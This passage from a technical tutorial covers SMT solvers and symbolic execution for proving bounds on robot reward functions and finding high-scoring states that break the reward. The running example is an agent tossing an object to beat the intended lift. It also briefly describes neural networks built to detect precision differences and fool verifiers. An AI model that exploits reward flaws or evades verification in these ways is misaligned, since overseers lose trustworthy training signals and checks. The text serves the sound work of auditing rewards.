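The test programs call 431 functions of the GNU Scientific Library, a widely used C library for numerical work. Each program had one hour and each query 30 seconds, and Yang and colleagues repeated every experiment 20 times. They measured how many statements each method reached. These are the averages for breadth-first search, with the best solver for each method and the team's own combined method in the last row:

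| Method | Elementary functions (82 programs) | Algorithms (131) | Special functions (218) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 2,649 (Z3) | 7,194 (Bitwuzla) | 15,019 (Bitwuzla) |
| Real-number solver (dReal) | 2,353 | 5,683 | 13,273 |
| Fuzzing | 2,713 | 6,794 | 15,028 |
| Integer simulation | 2,466 | 6,598 | 13,054 |
| Distance minimization | 2,185 | 4,527 | 8,326 |
| Combined method | 2,750 | 7,110 | 15,733 |

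Fuzzing did best on the elementary functions because it only has to run calls such as `sin` and `exp`, while an exact solver has to analyse them. Exact solvers did best on the algorithms because these contain many equations with few solutions, which fuzzers are bad at solving. Yang and colleagues report that JFS solved x³ > 27 in under a second but needed more than a minute for "x = 1 and y = 1". The two methods were almost equal on the special functions. With depth-first search, which produces longer path conditions, Bitwuzla did slightly better.

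The real-number solver was fast at first but fell behind because its rounded solutions often failed the original test. Integer simulation added so many paths that KLEE ran out of memory and discarded some at random. Under depth-first search, integer simulation reached only 8,147 statements of the special functions. The choice of solver mattered as much as the method. MathSAT5 and Bitwuzla are both exact, but under breadth-first search MathSAT5 reached 8,766 statements of the special functions, far fewer than Bitwuzla.

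The combined method tries the cheap steps first:

1. An exact solver checks the simple part of the formula, which contains no products of floating-point unknowns and no library functions. If that part is unsat, so is the whole formula.
2. If the simple part has a solution, the method tests it on the whole formula.
3. If the test fails, dReal solves the floating-point part over the reals, and the method tests the rounded solution.
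4. If that fails too, the fuzzer starts from the rounded solution.

Across the three groups, the combined method reached about 3 percent more statements than Bitwuzla under breadth-first search and 6 percent more under depth-first search. It also found about 3,740 floating-point exceptions under breadth-first search, 12 percent more than fuzzing alone. Most were ordinary rounding errors, and some of the others can't occur in practice because they require inputs that violate the functions' preconditions, which Yang and colleagues ignored.

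For a reward, the combined method is useful for finding states but rarely for proving bounds. Suppose the lifting reward starts from 2·exp(−5d) and we ask for a score above 30. The condition r > 30 contains the exponential, so the simple part leaves it out and contains only the ranges and height tests, which have plenty of solutions on any feasible path. The method can therefore never prove that r ≤ 30, although this is obviously true.

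### Turning constraints into a distance

goSAT did badly in that comparison, but newer solvers that also minimize a distance do much better. The idea goes back to XSat (2016) and goSAT (2017). Suppose we look for a state without contact that scores above 24, on the path where h is above 0.3. The path's score is −d + 20h + 5. goSAT measures how far a state is from satisfying r > 24 by subtracting its score from 24 and adding 1, because an equal score isn't enough:

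| State | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1, h = 0.5 | 14 | 11 |
| d = 1, h = 0.9 | 22 | 3 |
| d = 0, h = 0.9 | 23 | 2 |
| d = 0, h = 1 | 25 | 0 |

With several constraints, the solver adds their distances. A sum of zero means the state satisfies all of them. The solver only computes the distance at given points, so it can run `exp` or `sin` without using any of their mathematical properties.

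A small distance doesn't always lead to a solution. A search can get stuck at a point where every small step increases the distance. Rounding causes another problem. The constraints x > 0 and x ≤ 10⁻¹⁶⁰ have solutions, but x = 0 isn't one of them, although it misses by only a tiny amount. Grater, a solver from 2025, accepts a point once its distance falls below a tolerance, so it can report sat for a formula that has no solution. XSat avoids this error by measuring distance in steps from one machine number to the next, but this makes the distance jump so much that it is hard to minimize. For example, double precision has about 3.4 quadrillion such steps between a score of 14 and a score of 24.

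*Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (Zhang, Fu and Ravindran, January 2026) presents StageSAT, a solver that uses three distances in turn. StageSAT starts with squared differences, which are smooth and lead quickly to a promising region. It then counts steps between machine numbers, and finally moves each input a few steps in either direction to remove the remaining errors. It reports sat only if the final distance is exactly zero and a check in exact arithmetic confirms the solution.

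For linear equations, StageSAT also uses a point's geometric distance to their solutions instead of a sum of squared errors, so every step that reduces this term moves the point closer to the solutions. A sum of squared errors doesn't guarantee this. For example, the constraints x = 1 and y = x have only one solution, (1, 1). The sum of the squares of x − 1 and y − x is 1 at (2, 2) and 2 at (2, 1), although (2, 1) is closer to the solution.

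GradSAT, a newer version of the same approach, adjusts the weight of each constraint (Zhang, 2026, *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization*). In an unweighted sum, constraints with large numbers can dominate. If one constraint is violated by 200 newtons of contact force and another by 0.002 metres of height, the optimizer will work almost entirely on the force. GradSAT adapts a method for training neural networks on several tasks at once. It measures the size of each constraint's gradient with respect to the inputs and how much of the constraint's original distance remains, then gives more weight to constraints whose distance is shrinking more slowly. It does this on a graphics processor and leaves the last steps to StageSAT's final stage.

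Both papers use the same 49 large formulas, of which 26 are sat and 23 unsat, with a limit of 20 minutes each. A timeout counts as 20 minutes in the average time:

| Solver | Solutions found, of 26 | Unsat proved, of 23 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwuzla | 19 | 20 | 444 s |
| cvc5 | 19 | 17 | 493 s |
| MathSAT5 | 12 | 14 | 648 s |
| Z3 | 10 | 6 | 911 s |
| XSat | 12 | none | 134 s |
| goSAT | 8 | none | 8 s |
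| StageSAT | 24 | none | 208 s |
| GradSAT | 24 | none | 105 s |

The distance-based solvers can't prove unsat, because failing to reach zero may only mean that the search got stuck. XSat answers "unsat" anyway, and 12 of its 35 unsat answers here were wrong. StageSAT calls the same result an "unsat-guess". All 21 of its guesses on these formulas were correct, but that accuracy depended on how well it searched. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the squared differences with plain ones, the solver made 27 such guesses on a set with only 23 unsat formulas, so at least four were wrong. An unsat-guess is therefore a reason to try to prove a bound on the reward, but it doesn't prove the bound.

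The two kinds of solver fail on different formulas. StageSAT solved a formula with 381 variables in about six minutes, while Bitwuzla found no solution in 48 hours. Bitwuzla proved another formula, with 114 variables, unsatisfiable in a hundredth of a second, while StageSAT reached its 20-minute limit without a result. It therefore makes sense to run both at once for a bound query. StageSAT leaves NaN and the infinities out of its search, so finding states with those scores requires an exact solver.

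Some of GradSAT's reported gain in speed over StageSAT may come from different hardware. Zhang describes a single machine for all the experiments, but the times for the other solvers match those in the StageSAT paper to the hundredth of a second, which suggests that Zhang copied them. Zhang's paper is also inconsistent about when GradSAT reports a solution. The text requires an exact check, but the pseudocode accepts a point as soon as its distance falls below a tolerance, as Grater does. Running the original reward code on each returned state shows whether it is a real solution.

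### Proving properties with Stainless

Stainless is a verifier for programs in Scala, a language that runs on the Java platform. The programmer writes down what a function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its result. Stainless turns these statements into formulas and gives them to several SMT solvers. Gilot, Bergström and Darulova (2026), in *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless*, added exact floating-point arithmetic to it. For the lifting reward, the input would look like this:

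```scala
def liftingReward(d: Double, h: Double, c: Boolean): Double = {
  require(d.isFinite && h.isFinite)
  require(0.0 <= d && d <= 2.0 && 0.0 <= h && h <= 1.0)
  val r1 = if (c) -d + 1.0 else -d
  val r2 = if (h > 0.1) r1 + 20.0 * h else r1
  if (h > 0.3) r2 + 5.0 else r2
}.ensuring(r => r <= 26.0)
```

The bound of 26 holds in double precision. If the bound is 25, a solver can return a counterexample, such as the state d = 0, h = 1 with contact.

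By default, Stainless also checks that no comparison involves NaN, which is useful for rewards. If a faulty sensor sets h to NaN, both height tests of the lifting reward fail, as any such comparison with NaN does, and the program returns −d or −d + 1. The score looks normal, so nobody would notice the fault from the training curve. Gilot and colleagues examined 103 floating-point functions from public Scala projects. Nine compared floating-point numbers, and none of the nine handled NaN properly.

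In one example, Gilot and colleagues checked a function from Apache Spark, a framework for processing large data sets. The function computes −4·label / (1 + exp(2·label·prediction)), and they required that finite inputs never produce NaN. Stainless found a counterexample with a huge label and a prediction of 0. The function multiplies 2 by the label first, which overflows to infinity, and infinity times 0 is NaN. Multiplying the label by the prediction first avoids the problem, and Stainless proved that the corrected version meets the requirement. The two versions are equivalent over the real numbers, so a solver for real arithmetic could not have found the bug.

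Gilot and colleagues grouped the 103 functions into 79 test cases, some of them corrected versions of faulty code, and gave the solvers five minutes for each formula. Stainless either proved the stated properties or found a real counterexample in 82 percent of the cases. This is more encouraging than the results for symbolic execution, but most of the properties concerned ranges, signs and special values. An exact maximum can be harder to prove because it depends on every term of the reward.

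Of the 1,600 formulas from these cases, cvc5 solved 1,595 and Z3 solved 1,528. Bitwuzla solved 489 and couldn't read another 1,107, most likely because they used integers or structured data types. On the formulas that all three could read, Bitwuzla was the fastest and Z3 the slowest. Bitwuzla should therefore work well for a reward reduced to doubles and Boolean flags.

### Calls to exp and sin

The floating-point theory has operations for square root, absolute value, minimum and maximum, and a harness should use these instead of the library code that computes them. In Liew and colleagues' study, Imperial's tool at first ran the library code for `sqrt` and `fabs` symbolically, but the extra paths slowed it down so much that the team switched to the solver's operations.

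Solvers define the remainder operation differently from most languages. Gilot and colleagues point out that `14.5 % 1.5` is 1.0 in Scala but −0.5 in the solver's theory, which rounds the quotient to the nearest whole number. In the solver, a reward that wraps an angle with `angle % 360` would turn 350 degrees into −10. One can write x − n·floor(x/n) instead, although it may round slightly differently.

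The theory has no operation for exponentials or sines. A program's calls to them can be handled in three ways. One is to include the source code of the mathematical library. This gives the program's exact results, but the formulas become enormous. Gilot and colleagues did this only to prove general facts about the functions, and even those proofs were slow. The proof for `expm1`, which computes exp(x) − 1, took about 66 minutes. For sine, they had to simplify the code first, and one step of the proof still took 20 minutes. On billions of test inputs, the simplified sine returned either the same floating-point number as the original or an adjacent one.

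A stub that returns any double is quick, but the solver can then set the result to infinity or NaN. If the lifting reward starts from 2·exp(−5d), using such a stub for exp makes every bound fail.

The third way is to add axioms, which are facts about the function that the solver can use without having its code. Stainless does this by default, using facts proved from the library source. For our reward, the range from 0 to 1 that was enough over the reals is also enough here, except that it must now include 0, because the computer rounds exp(−1000) to 0.

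Axioms can also be too weak. Nineteen of Gilot and colleagues' 79 test cases used functions such as exp and sin. Stainless proved five of these, found real counterexamples for five, and timed out on one. For the other eight, it returned spurious counterexamples, because the solver had picked a value that the axioms allowed but the function never returns. The remedy, as over the reals, is to add a stronger axiom.

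The linear fact from the section on real arithmetic, exp(−5d) ≤ 0.368 for d ≥ 0.2, also holds for floating-point numbers because 0.368 is about 0.0001 above the exact value at d = 0.2. Library functions in single or double precision normally have much smaller errors than that, so the proof should still hold if training moves to a machine whose `exp` rounds the last digit differently.

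## What to do when the solver times out

A query about a realistic reward program will eventually return `unknown`, usually because it has reached its time limit. This is not evidence that the reward is safe, and the term that slowed the solver down may even be the one an agent could exploit. A script that uses `if s.check() != sat: print("bound holds")` will wrongly print "bound holds" after every timeout, so the condition has to be `== unsat`.

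The lifting reward is too simple to time out, so most of the examples here use a longer version:

```python
r = 2 * exp(-5 * d)              # replaces r = -d
...                              # contact and height tests as before
r = r + 3 * h * cos(tilt)        # keep the object upright
r = r - 0.1 * (a*a + b*b)        # motor effort
```

The tilt ranges from −π to π, and the motor commands a and b range from −1 to 1. The highest score is 31, at d = 0 and h = 1 with contact, no tilt and no effort.

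### Finding the slow part

A path-by-path search can be slow because it makes a huge number of easy queries or because it is stuck on one hard query. The script `klee-stats`, described on KLEE's *Tools* page, reports the number of queries, their average size and the time spent in the solver. If KLEE has spent 50 minutes in the solver on 300,000 queries, the average query took 10 milliseconds, and the problem is the number of paths. Merging and pruning can reduce that number, but simplifying the arithmetic doesn't. If KLEE made only 40 queries in that time, the average was 75 seconds, and the formulas are too hard.

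An average can hide a single query that took 49 of the 50 minutes. KLEE's `-use-query-log=solver:smt2` option writes the queries to a file, and `-min-query-time-to-log` limits the file to the slow ones, as Busse explained in *Timed-out solver queries* (2020), a post on KLEE's mailing list. One can then run a slow query on its own, in any solver. A gap in the statistics can also be a sign of a long query, which can keep KLEE from writing new entries.

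If Z3 receives the whole program as one formula, there is only one query to examine. When Z3 returns `unknown`, `s.reason_unknown()` shows whether it ran out of time or stopped because its methods don't cover the formula. In the second case, a longer time limit won't help.

To find the hard term, delete the terms one at a time and run the query again. Suppose the query r > 32 times out after 60 seconds, and the shortened versions give these (invented) results:

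| Term deleted | Result |
|---|---|
| `2 * exp(-5 * d)` | unknown after 60 s |
| `0.1 * (a*a + b*b)` | unknown after 60 s |
| `3 * h * cos(tilt)` | unsat after 0.4 s |

The product of the height and the cosine makes the query hard. Deleting a term changes the reward, so the unsat answer doesn't apply to the original reward and only the solving time matters here. If no single deletion helps, there may be two hard terms. In that case, it is easier to start with only the ranges and the height tests and add the other terms back one by one. Solver times also vary by chance, so it is worth repeating each run with a few random seeds before concluding that a term is hard.

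### What each remedy costs

The remedies below are in the order in which to try them. They differ in what an answer still proves about the original reward program:

| Remedy | A witness | A proof |
|---|---|---|
| Remove terms that can't affect the question | stays valid | stays valid |
| Fix some inputs to constants | stays valid | covers only those constants |
| Lower the precision | needs checking in the original code | doesn't carry over |
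| Replace a hard term with its range | may be false | stays valid |
| Run several solvers | stays valid | stays valid |
| Split the input ranges | one piece is enough | needs every piece |

The effort term is a good candidate for removal because it can only lower the score. The variables a and b appear nowhere else, so the solver can always set both to 0, and deleting the term leaves the maximum at 31. If another line used a, the maximum without the effort term would still be a valid upper bound, but a witness might incur an effort penalty that the shortened formula omits.

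When a proof finishes, the solver can return an unsat core, a set of constraints that already contradict each other, so the proof doesn't need the rest. For the original lifting reward, the proof of r ≤ 26 needs d ≥ 0 and h ≤ 1, but not d ≤ 2 or h ≥ 0. Cores often contain unnecessary constraints too. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner, 2026) shrinks them by negating one constraint at a time. If the formula is still unsat, that constraint can be dropped. Each check has a limit of 5,000 conflicts, and a constraint stays in the core if its check reaches the limit.

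*Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya et al.) attributes 78 percent of the erratic solver behaviour in existing program-verification queries to irrelevant context, meaning facts in the query that the proof doesn't use. A reward formula usually has fewer such facts, so removing them may help less. KLEE does some of this pruning automatically. Its *Solver Chain* includes an independence solver, which separates constraints that share no variables.

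Fixing an input to a constant is a quick way to find a witness. With tilt set to 0, the hard term becomes 3h, and a query for a score above 30 can return the 31-point state. The original code gives that state the same score. A poorly chosen constant can exclude high-scoring states. With tilt set to π, the cosine is −1 and the highest score is 25, so the same query returns unsat even though the 31-point state exists. States from simulator runs are a good source of constants.

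Lowering the precision makes floating-point circuits much smaller. A double has 53 significant binary digits and a single-precision number has 24, so a multiplier adds about 576 bit products instead of 2,809. However, a result of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" in single precision may not hold in double precision. In the earlier example, the height is 0.1 plus a lift of at most 0.2, and rounding in double precision earns the 5-point bonus. In single precision, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds to the same number as 0.3, so the test `h > 0.3` always fails. A solver would correctly prove that the single-precision program never scores more than about 7, while the real program can score 12.

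Replacing a hard term with its range adds impossible states to the search, whereas fixing an input removes real ones. The upright term lies between −3 and 3, and the exponential lies between 0 and 1. With these ranges, the solver only has to maximize a linear score, and it proves that r never exceeds 31. The witness from the query with tilt set to 0 reaches 31, so the two remedies together give the exact maximum without computing a cosine.

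Constraining the upright term only by its range can give a false witness, as with the exponential in the section on real arithmetic. If we ask whether an object at or below 0.1 m can score above 4, the solver may combine h = 0 with an upright term of 3 and return a score of 6, although the true maximum at these heights is 3.3. Adding the fact that the term never exceeds 3h rules out this witness and keeps the formula linear.

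Range reasoning can also run as a quick first step. In *PARTI*, Soria Dustmann, Wehrle and Cadar (2018) built an interval solver into KLEE alongside an ordinary SMT solver. They report that it almost never hurt performance and often made KLEE at least ten times faster.

### Several solvers and several seeds

Running several solvers on the same formula requires only more computing power. Palikareva and Cadar (2013), in *Multi-solver Support in Symbolic Execution*, found that for most queries you can't predict which solver will be faster. They recommend running several in parallel and taking the first answer, an approach called a portfolio. Yang and colleagues' combined method does something similar in sequence.

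A query that times out in one solver may be easy for another. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, collected 100 KLEE queries that had timed out in cvc5, Z3 or both, then shuffled the constraints in each query and ran the shuffled versions. cvc5 solved 12 percent of them within the time limit, while Z3 solved 99 percent, in 11 seconds on average. This shows how much a second solver can help, but it isn't a fair ranking of the two, since most of the queries were probably in the sample because cvc5 had failed on them.

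The same solver can also be fast on one version of a formula and slow on another that means exactly the same. Solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try next, and they often break ties by the order of the constraints or variables. An early choice can then lead to a much longer search. This is called instability, and several groups have measured it:

| Study | What changed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
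| Evans and colleagues, hard ESBMC queries | order of constraints | 29% unstable in Z3 |
| Evans and colleagues, hard KLEE queries | order of constraints | 1% unstable in Z3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 17,043 proof queries | order, names and random seeds | 2.6% unstable in Z3, up to 5.0% in one project |

Evans and colleagues count a query as unstable if the solving times of its versions vary by at least as much as their average, or if some versions finish and others time out. In some cases, the original query took nearly sixteen minutes and its fastest reordering took almost no time. Among the queries whose versions all finished, the slower ones tended to vary more, so a retry is most likely to help with slow queries.

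*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 versions of each proof query for each type of change. In the least stable project, shuffling alone revealed 37 percent of the unstable queries, while new random seeds alone revealed only 4 percent. So a proof about a reward that succeeds with five seeds may still fail after someone reorders two lines of code.

All the queries in *Mariposa* were meant to be unsat, so proofs can be unstable. But *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) reports that, for one type of planning problem, reordering groups of constraints changed the running time by more than 25 percent but did not affect the unsat queries. It is easy to test whether a particular reward has unstable proofs by running the solver on a few shuffled copies of its unsat query.

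Upgrading the solver can have the same effect as editing the formula. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable in one version of Z3 and unstable in a later one, and traced 192 of them to two small changes in how Z3 orders the parts of a formula. Z3's developers were already investigating both changes and have since merged a fix. This fits the view of Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, that much instability comes from engineering problems that can be fixed. It makes sense to use one solver version throughout a reward project and to record which one.

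Another precaution is to write the constraints and variable names in a standard order. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten shuffled and renamed copies of about 41,000 benchmark problems. The typical deviation in Z3's total time fell from 324 to 106 seconds on the quantifier-free floating-point problems, and from 188 to 132 seconds on the quantifier-free nonlinear real problems. These deviations are small compared with totals of more than 25,000 seconds because fast and slow runs largely cancel out over thousands of problems. The time for a single query can vary proportionally much more. *Sundance* (2026) lists this and several other countermeasures and concludes that none fully solves the problem.

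Z3's solving time can vary a lot with the random seed and the order of the constraints, so it can help to run a portfolio of eight copies in parallel, each with a different seed and order. Only one copy needs to finish quickly. Adding more copies eventually stops helping much, because a portfolio is never faster than its fastest member.

### From L to U

Even if no query finds the exact maximum, the search can give an interval that contains it. The lower end, L, is the highest score that the original code has returned for an allowed state. The upper end, U, is the lowest bound that a solver has proved for all allowed states. A confirmed witness raises L, a proof lowers U, and an unknown result changes neither.

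*Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) uses such a search in Rosa, a tool that bounds the rounding errors of numerical programs. Rosa first computes a rough but safe range for an expression, then narrows it by binary search with Z3. If Z3 times out or returns unknown, Rosa stops and keeps the last bound it proved. For a reward, trying a few other values before stopping is worthwhile, because it is usually easier to prove an upper bound close to U or find a witness that reaches a value close to L.

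The interval between the best confirmed score and the proved upper bound is often enough to make a decision. If the best confirmed score without contact is 23 and the intended state scores only 7, the lifting reward needs repair whether the true maximum is 23 or 25. If training only requires scores to stay below 30, a proved upper bound of 28 is enough.

When the interval is too wide, the upper bound is often too loose, because it adds the largest value of each term even when the tests behind those values can't all be true at once. For example, if the program gives a bonus of 10 when x is below 0 and another 10 when x is above 0, the sum is 20 but the true maximum is 10.

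Bounds also become loose when an input appears in several terms. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each operation separately, so if x lies between 0 and 1, it gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, even though the result is always 0. It also doesn't account for constraints between inputs. In an example from *Towards a Compiler for Reals*, x lies between 1 and 5, y lies between −1 and 2, and x is less than y. Interval arithmetic gives y − 2x a range from −11 to 0. Using the constraint to limit x to at most 2 narrows the range to −5 to 0.

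### Splitting the ranges

Splitting an input's range into pieces, as dReal does with its boxes, makes such bounds tighter, because the inputs that maximize different terms are closer together within a small piece. The highest of the pieces' bounds is a bound for the whole range.

The lifting reward with 20h² subtracted has its maximum of 11 at h = 0.5 with contact. If we can only bound each term separately, the bound for a piece is 1 for contact, plus 20 times its greatest height, minus 20 times the square of its lowest height, plus 5 if any height in the piece is above 0.3. On the full range this gives 26, because it uses h = 1 in the 20h term and h = 0 in the 20h² term.

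L starts at 5.2, the score of the intended state. In each round, we cut the remaining pieces in half, compute their bounds, and run the code at the middle of each new piece, with contact and d = 0. We then drop every piece whose bound is no higher than L:

| Round | Pieces checked | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 5.2 | 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.75 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.69 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.92 | 13.5 |
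| 4 | 10 | 10.98 | 12.25 |

After four rounds, the maximum must lie between 10.98 and 12.25. The piece from 0 to 0.25 drops out in round 2 because its bound is only 6. A path search prunes in the same way, by comparing bounds with the best value found. A real solver normally shrinks the interval faster than these crude bounds do, because it can handle all the terms of a piece together.

The same method can support a mathematical proof. *MAX BISECTION might be harder to approximate than MAX CUT* (2025) verifies one of its bounds by checking regions with interval arithmetic and subdividing only those where the result is inconclusive.

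The first cuts should be at the thresholds in the code, such as 0.1 and 0.3 for the lifting reward, because cuts elsewhere may never lower the bound. With the two bonuses for x below and above 0, a single cut at 0 lowers the bound from 20 to 10. But if x ranges from −1 to 2 and we always cut in the middle, no cut falls on 0, so one piece always contains values on both sides and the bound stays at 20 however many cuts we make.

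Splitting every input is rarely practical. Eight pieces for each of 12 inputs make about 69 billion combinations, so it is best to split only the one or two inputs that appear in the hard terms. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* tests this with Fluctuat, another tool for bounding rounding errors, by splitting the two most influential inputs of each program into 20 parts each. The bound became about 1,900 times tighter for a program called jet but didn't change for one called rigidBody. Both analyses took about 2 seconds instead of 1.

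Splitting can also make a single query faster, because the pieces can run in parallel. The whole query is sat if any piece is sat and unsat if every piece is unsat, so one piece that stays unknown prevents a proof of unsat. Shapiro and colleagues warn that badly chosen pieces can be harder than the original problem. They tested parallel solvers on problems from a competition track that selects hard ones, with eight threads and 20 minutes each. On 44 nonlinear real problems, splitting raised the number Z3 solved from 2 to 3. AriParti, a tool that splits the ranges of individual variables, went from 5 to 8. Splitting a hard nonlinear reward is therefore worth trying, but eight threads may well not be enough to solve it.

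### Setting a budget

Short limits are a good start because solvers often find their answers early, as they did in the competition on polynomial problems. Longer limits help only somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues raised their limit from 60 to 150 seconds, fewer queries were unsolvable, but the share of unstable ones hardly changed. If a query has failed with limits of both one minute and ten minutes, changing the formula is usually better than waiting an hour.

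Suppose we have split a reward's ranges into 64 pieces. We could give each piece 10 seconds, then give the unsolved ones a minute, and those still unsolved ten minutes. If 10 pieces are left after the first pass and 3 after the second, the whole search takes at most about 51 minutes on one processor. If no piece is solved, it takes almost 12 hours, so the search also needs an overall time limit. The parallel version of Z3 by Shapiro and colleagues similarly starts with a limit of 1,000 conflicts per piece and raises it by half each time a piece remains unsolved.

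Each pass should start with the pieces that have the highest upper bounds. U is the highest of these bounds, so working on a piece with a lower bound can't reduce it. When the overall limit is reached, the current L and U are still valid, and work can resume from the list of unsolved pieces.

Whether a query times out also depends on the machine. A proof that takes 50 seconds on a fast computer may time out at 60 seconds on a slower one, or on the same one when several solvers share too few processor cores. Z3's `rlimit` setting instead limits the number of operations the solver counts, which makes results more consistent between machines. Zhou and colleagues note that such counts may leave out some of the work and can change between solver versions. For a test that runs after every change to the reward, it is best to use `rlimit` along with a generous time limit to stop queries that `rlimit`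 misses.

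## Checking a result and stating what it proves

Anyone can check a witness by running the reward code on it. An unsat answer provides no state to run the code on, so checking it means looking for mistakes that would also have produced unsat.

### Replaying a witness

*Tests from Witnesses* (Beyer, Dangl and colleagues, 2018) automates this check for C programs. Its tools turn a witness into a small test, compile it with the unchanged program, and run it. In the paper's example, a program computes the mean of two 8-bit numbers, and a verification tool reports that the result is too small for 2 and 254. Running the program confirms this. The sum, 256, doesn't fit into eight bits and wraps around to 0, so the computed mean is 0.

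For a reward, the test puts the witness into a batch of one, calls the original function, and compares its score with the solver's. If they differ, compute the score at each stage between the formula and the original code. The first stage where something goes wrong narrows down the cause:

| Stage | Likely cause if the problem first appears here |
|---|---|
| Formula with the witness substituted | A violated constraint means that the solver returned a wrong witness |
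| Scalar version in double precision | Rounding, or a mistake in the formula |
| Scalar version in single precision | The result depends on the precision |
| Original code | A mistake in the scalar version, or a stub value that the real function doesn't return |

For the original lifting reward, a solver might return d = 0 and h = 0.3000000001 with contact. The score is just above 12, and evaluating the reward in double precision gives the same result. But simulators on graphics processors usually work in single precision, where this height rounds to the same number as 0.3, so the test `h > 0.3` fails and the score is 7. A difference as large as a whole bonus usually comes from a threshold like this one. Repeating the query with h at least 0.301 shows whether the flaw depends on rounding.

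A stub can cause a similar difference. In ManiSkill's peg task, the solver might set `grasping` to true while the gripper is a metre from the peg. The simulator's grasp check would then return false, and the score would drop by 0.2.

A failed replay doesn't always mean the witness is wrong. Beyer and colleagues collected 18,966 witnesses from 21 tools and confirmed 10,080 by running them and another 4,647 by other methods. Some witnesses described only part of the path to the error, so they didn't contain enough values to build a test. A witness for a reward usually gives a value for every input, so a failed replay is stronger evidence that the witness is wrong.

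### Can the simulator produce the state?

A successful replay shows that the code gives the state this score, but an agent may have no way to reach that state. Many simulators let you set positions directly, so you can test this quickly by loading the witness, advancing the simulation by one step, and reading the inputs again. For the lifting reward's 25-point witness, where the gripper is at distance zero without touching the object, the simulator would probably report contact immediately.

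Suppose the gripper and the object are shaped so that they always touch when d is below 0.02 m. We add the constraint that d is at least 0.02 when c is false, and search again. The solver now returns d = 0.02 and h = 1 without contact, for 24.98 points. The simulator accepts this state, and then the object falls.

We still need to check whether the robot's actions can reach the state the solver found. An object released at 0.3 m needs an upward speed of about 3.7 m/s to rise to 1 m. The arm may be too slow for that, but a gentle toss that lifts the object just above 0.3 m is enough to earn more reward than the intended state. A script that performs this toss from a normal starting position proves that the robot can do it. If a few scripts fail, it may still be possible.

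It also helps to look for a witness that is easier to reach. An optimizing solver can do this by minimizing the witness's distance from a recorded simulator state, while requiring a score above 7 and no contact.

This loop of searching, testing and adding constraints can end with a witness that the simulator reproduces, or with unsat, which proves the bound for all states that satisfy the added constraints. But it may never end if each constraint excludes too little. If we exclude only d = 0, the solver can return d = 0.001, then 0.0001, and so on. Even in double precision, there are about 4.6 quintillion numbers between 0 and 0.02. Each constraint should therefore have a physical justification and exclude a whole region.

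A constraint that excludes too many states ends the loop quickly with a false bound. For example, assuming that every raised object is in contact would exclude objects in flight. Each new constraint should be tested on recorded states, including some from random actions and throws, because recordings of successful lifts contain no objects in flight. If nobody can justify a constraint that would rule out the witness, the witness stays on the list of possible flaws.

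### When unsat proves nothing

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-generated code and hardware designs against the original request. It lists eight situations in which a proof wrongly certifies that a requirement is met, with a test for each. Several of these situations also occur with rewards.

The simplest cause of a misleading unsat result is a contradiction in the constraints, which makes every query unsat, even r > −1000. Running the solver without the reward condition detects this, because the remaining constraints should be sat. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to formal mathematics by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. A formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this check. It had been judged faithful to the original,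 although its assumptions could not all be true.

A contradiction that affects only some states is harder to notice. Suppose the harness for the original lifting reward contains these two constraints:

- If c is false, d is at least 0.02.
- If h is above 0.3, d is at most 0.01.

Someone added the second constraint on the assumption that only a gripper can hold an object that high. Together, the two constraints rule out every state with the object above 0.3 m and no contact, so "c false and r above 7" is unsat. If we drop the reward condition, the remaining conditions are sat, for example with the object on the table. Every branch of the program is also still reachable. The contradiction shows up only if we ask for a state on each of the six paths, because the path with no contact and h above 0.3 has none. The unsat core also helps because it contains both constraints, so we know that the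 proof depends on them and that someone should check whether they are true.

Other causes need their own tests:

- **Too few loop rounds.** Unwinding assertions detect this. In Shashank's experiments on code, eleven results held only up to a bound, and four of those failed beyond it.
- **A stub that is too narrow.** Log what the real function returns during simulator runs and check that the stub allows every logged value. A stub that returns at most three contact points is wrong if the log contains a four.
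- **A faulty translation.** *Automatic Testing of Symbolic Execution Engines* compares symbolic runs with ordinary runs of the same program. For a reward, fix the inputs to a recorded state and ask the tool whether the score can differ from the one the code returns. The answer should be unsat for every recorded state, apart from rounding.

CrossHair's changelog shows that translation faults occur in practice. Version 0.0.111 fixed an array comparison error that had made the tool confirm properties that had counterexamples. It also corrected the results of several powers, including 0.5 to the power of infinity, which the tool had computed as 1 instead of 0.

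Even a correct translation may not match the code that runs during training. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make this point about neural networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but in double precision it gives 1. Order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either precision, and parallel hardware may change the order from run to run. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. An ordinary reward contains no code designed to detect these differences, so the order of additions should matter mainly near thresholds.

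A proof can allow for rounding errors by letting each test come out true or false when its input is within, say, a millionth of the threshold, and by adding a small margin to the bound. The result then covers any precision and order of operations whose errors stay within those margins.

Planting a fault tests the whole chain at once. For example, one can add a line that gives 100 points when c is false and h is above 0.9, then repeat the query, which must now return sat. With the two contradictory constraints above, it would stay unsat, which reveals the problem. Shashank does something similar by making small changes to a design and reporting each change that none of the checked properties detects. Each planted fault tests only one part of the state space, so several are better than one, particularly in states that violate the intent predicate.

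### Wrong answers from solvers

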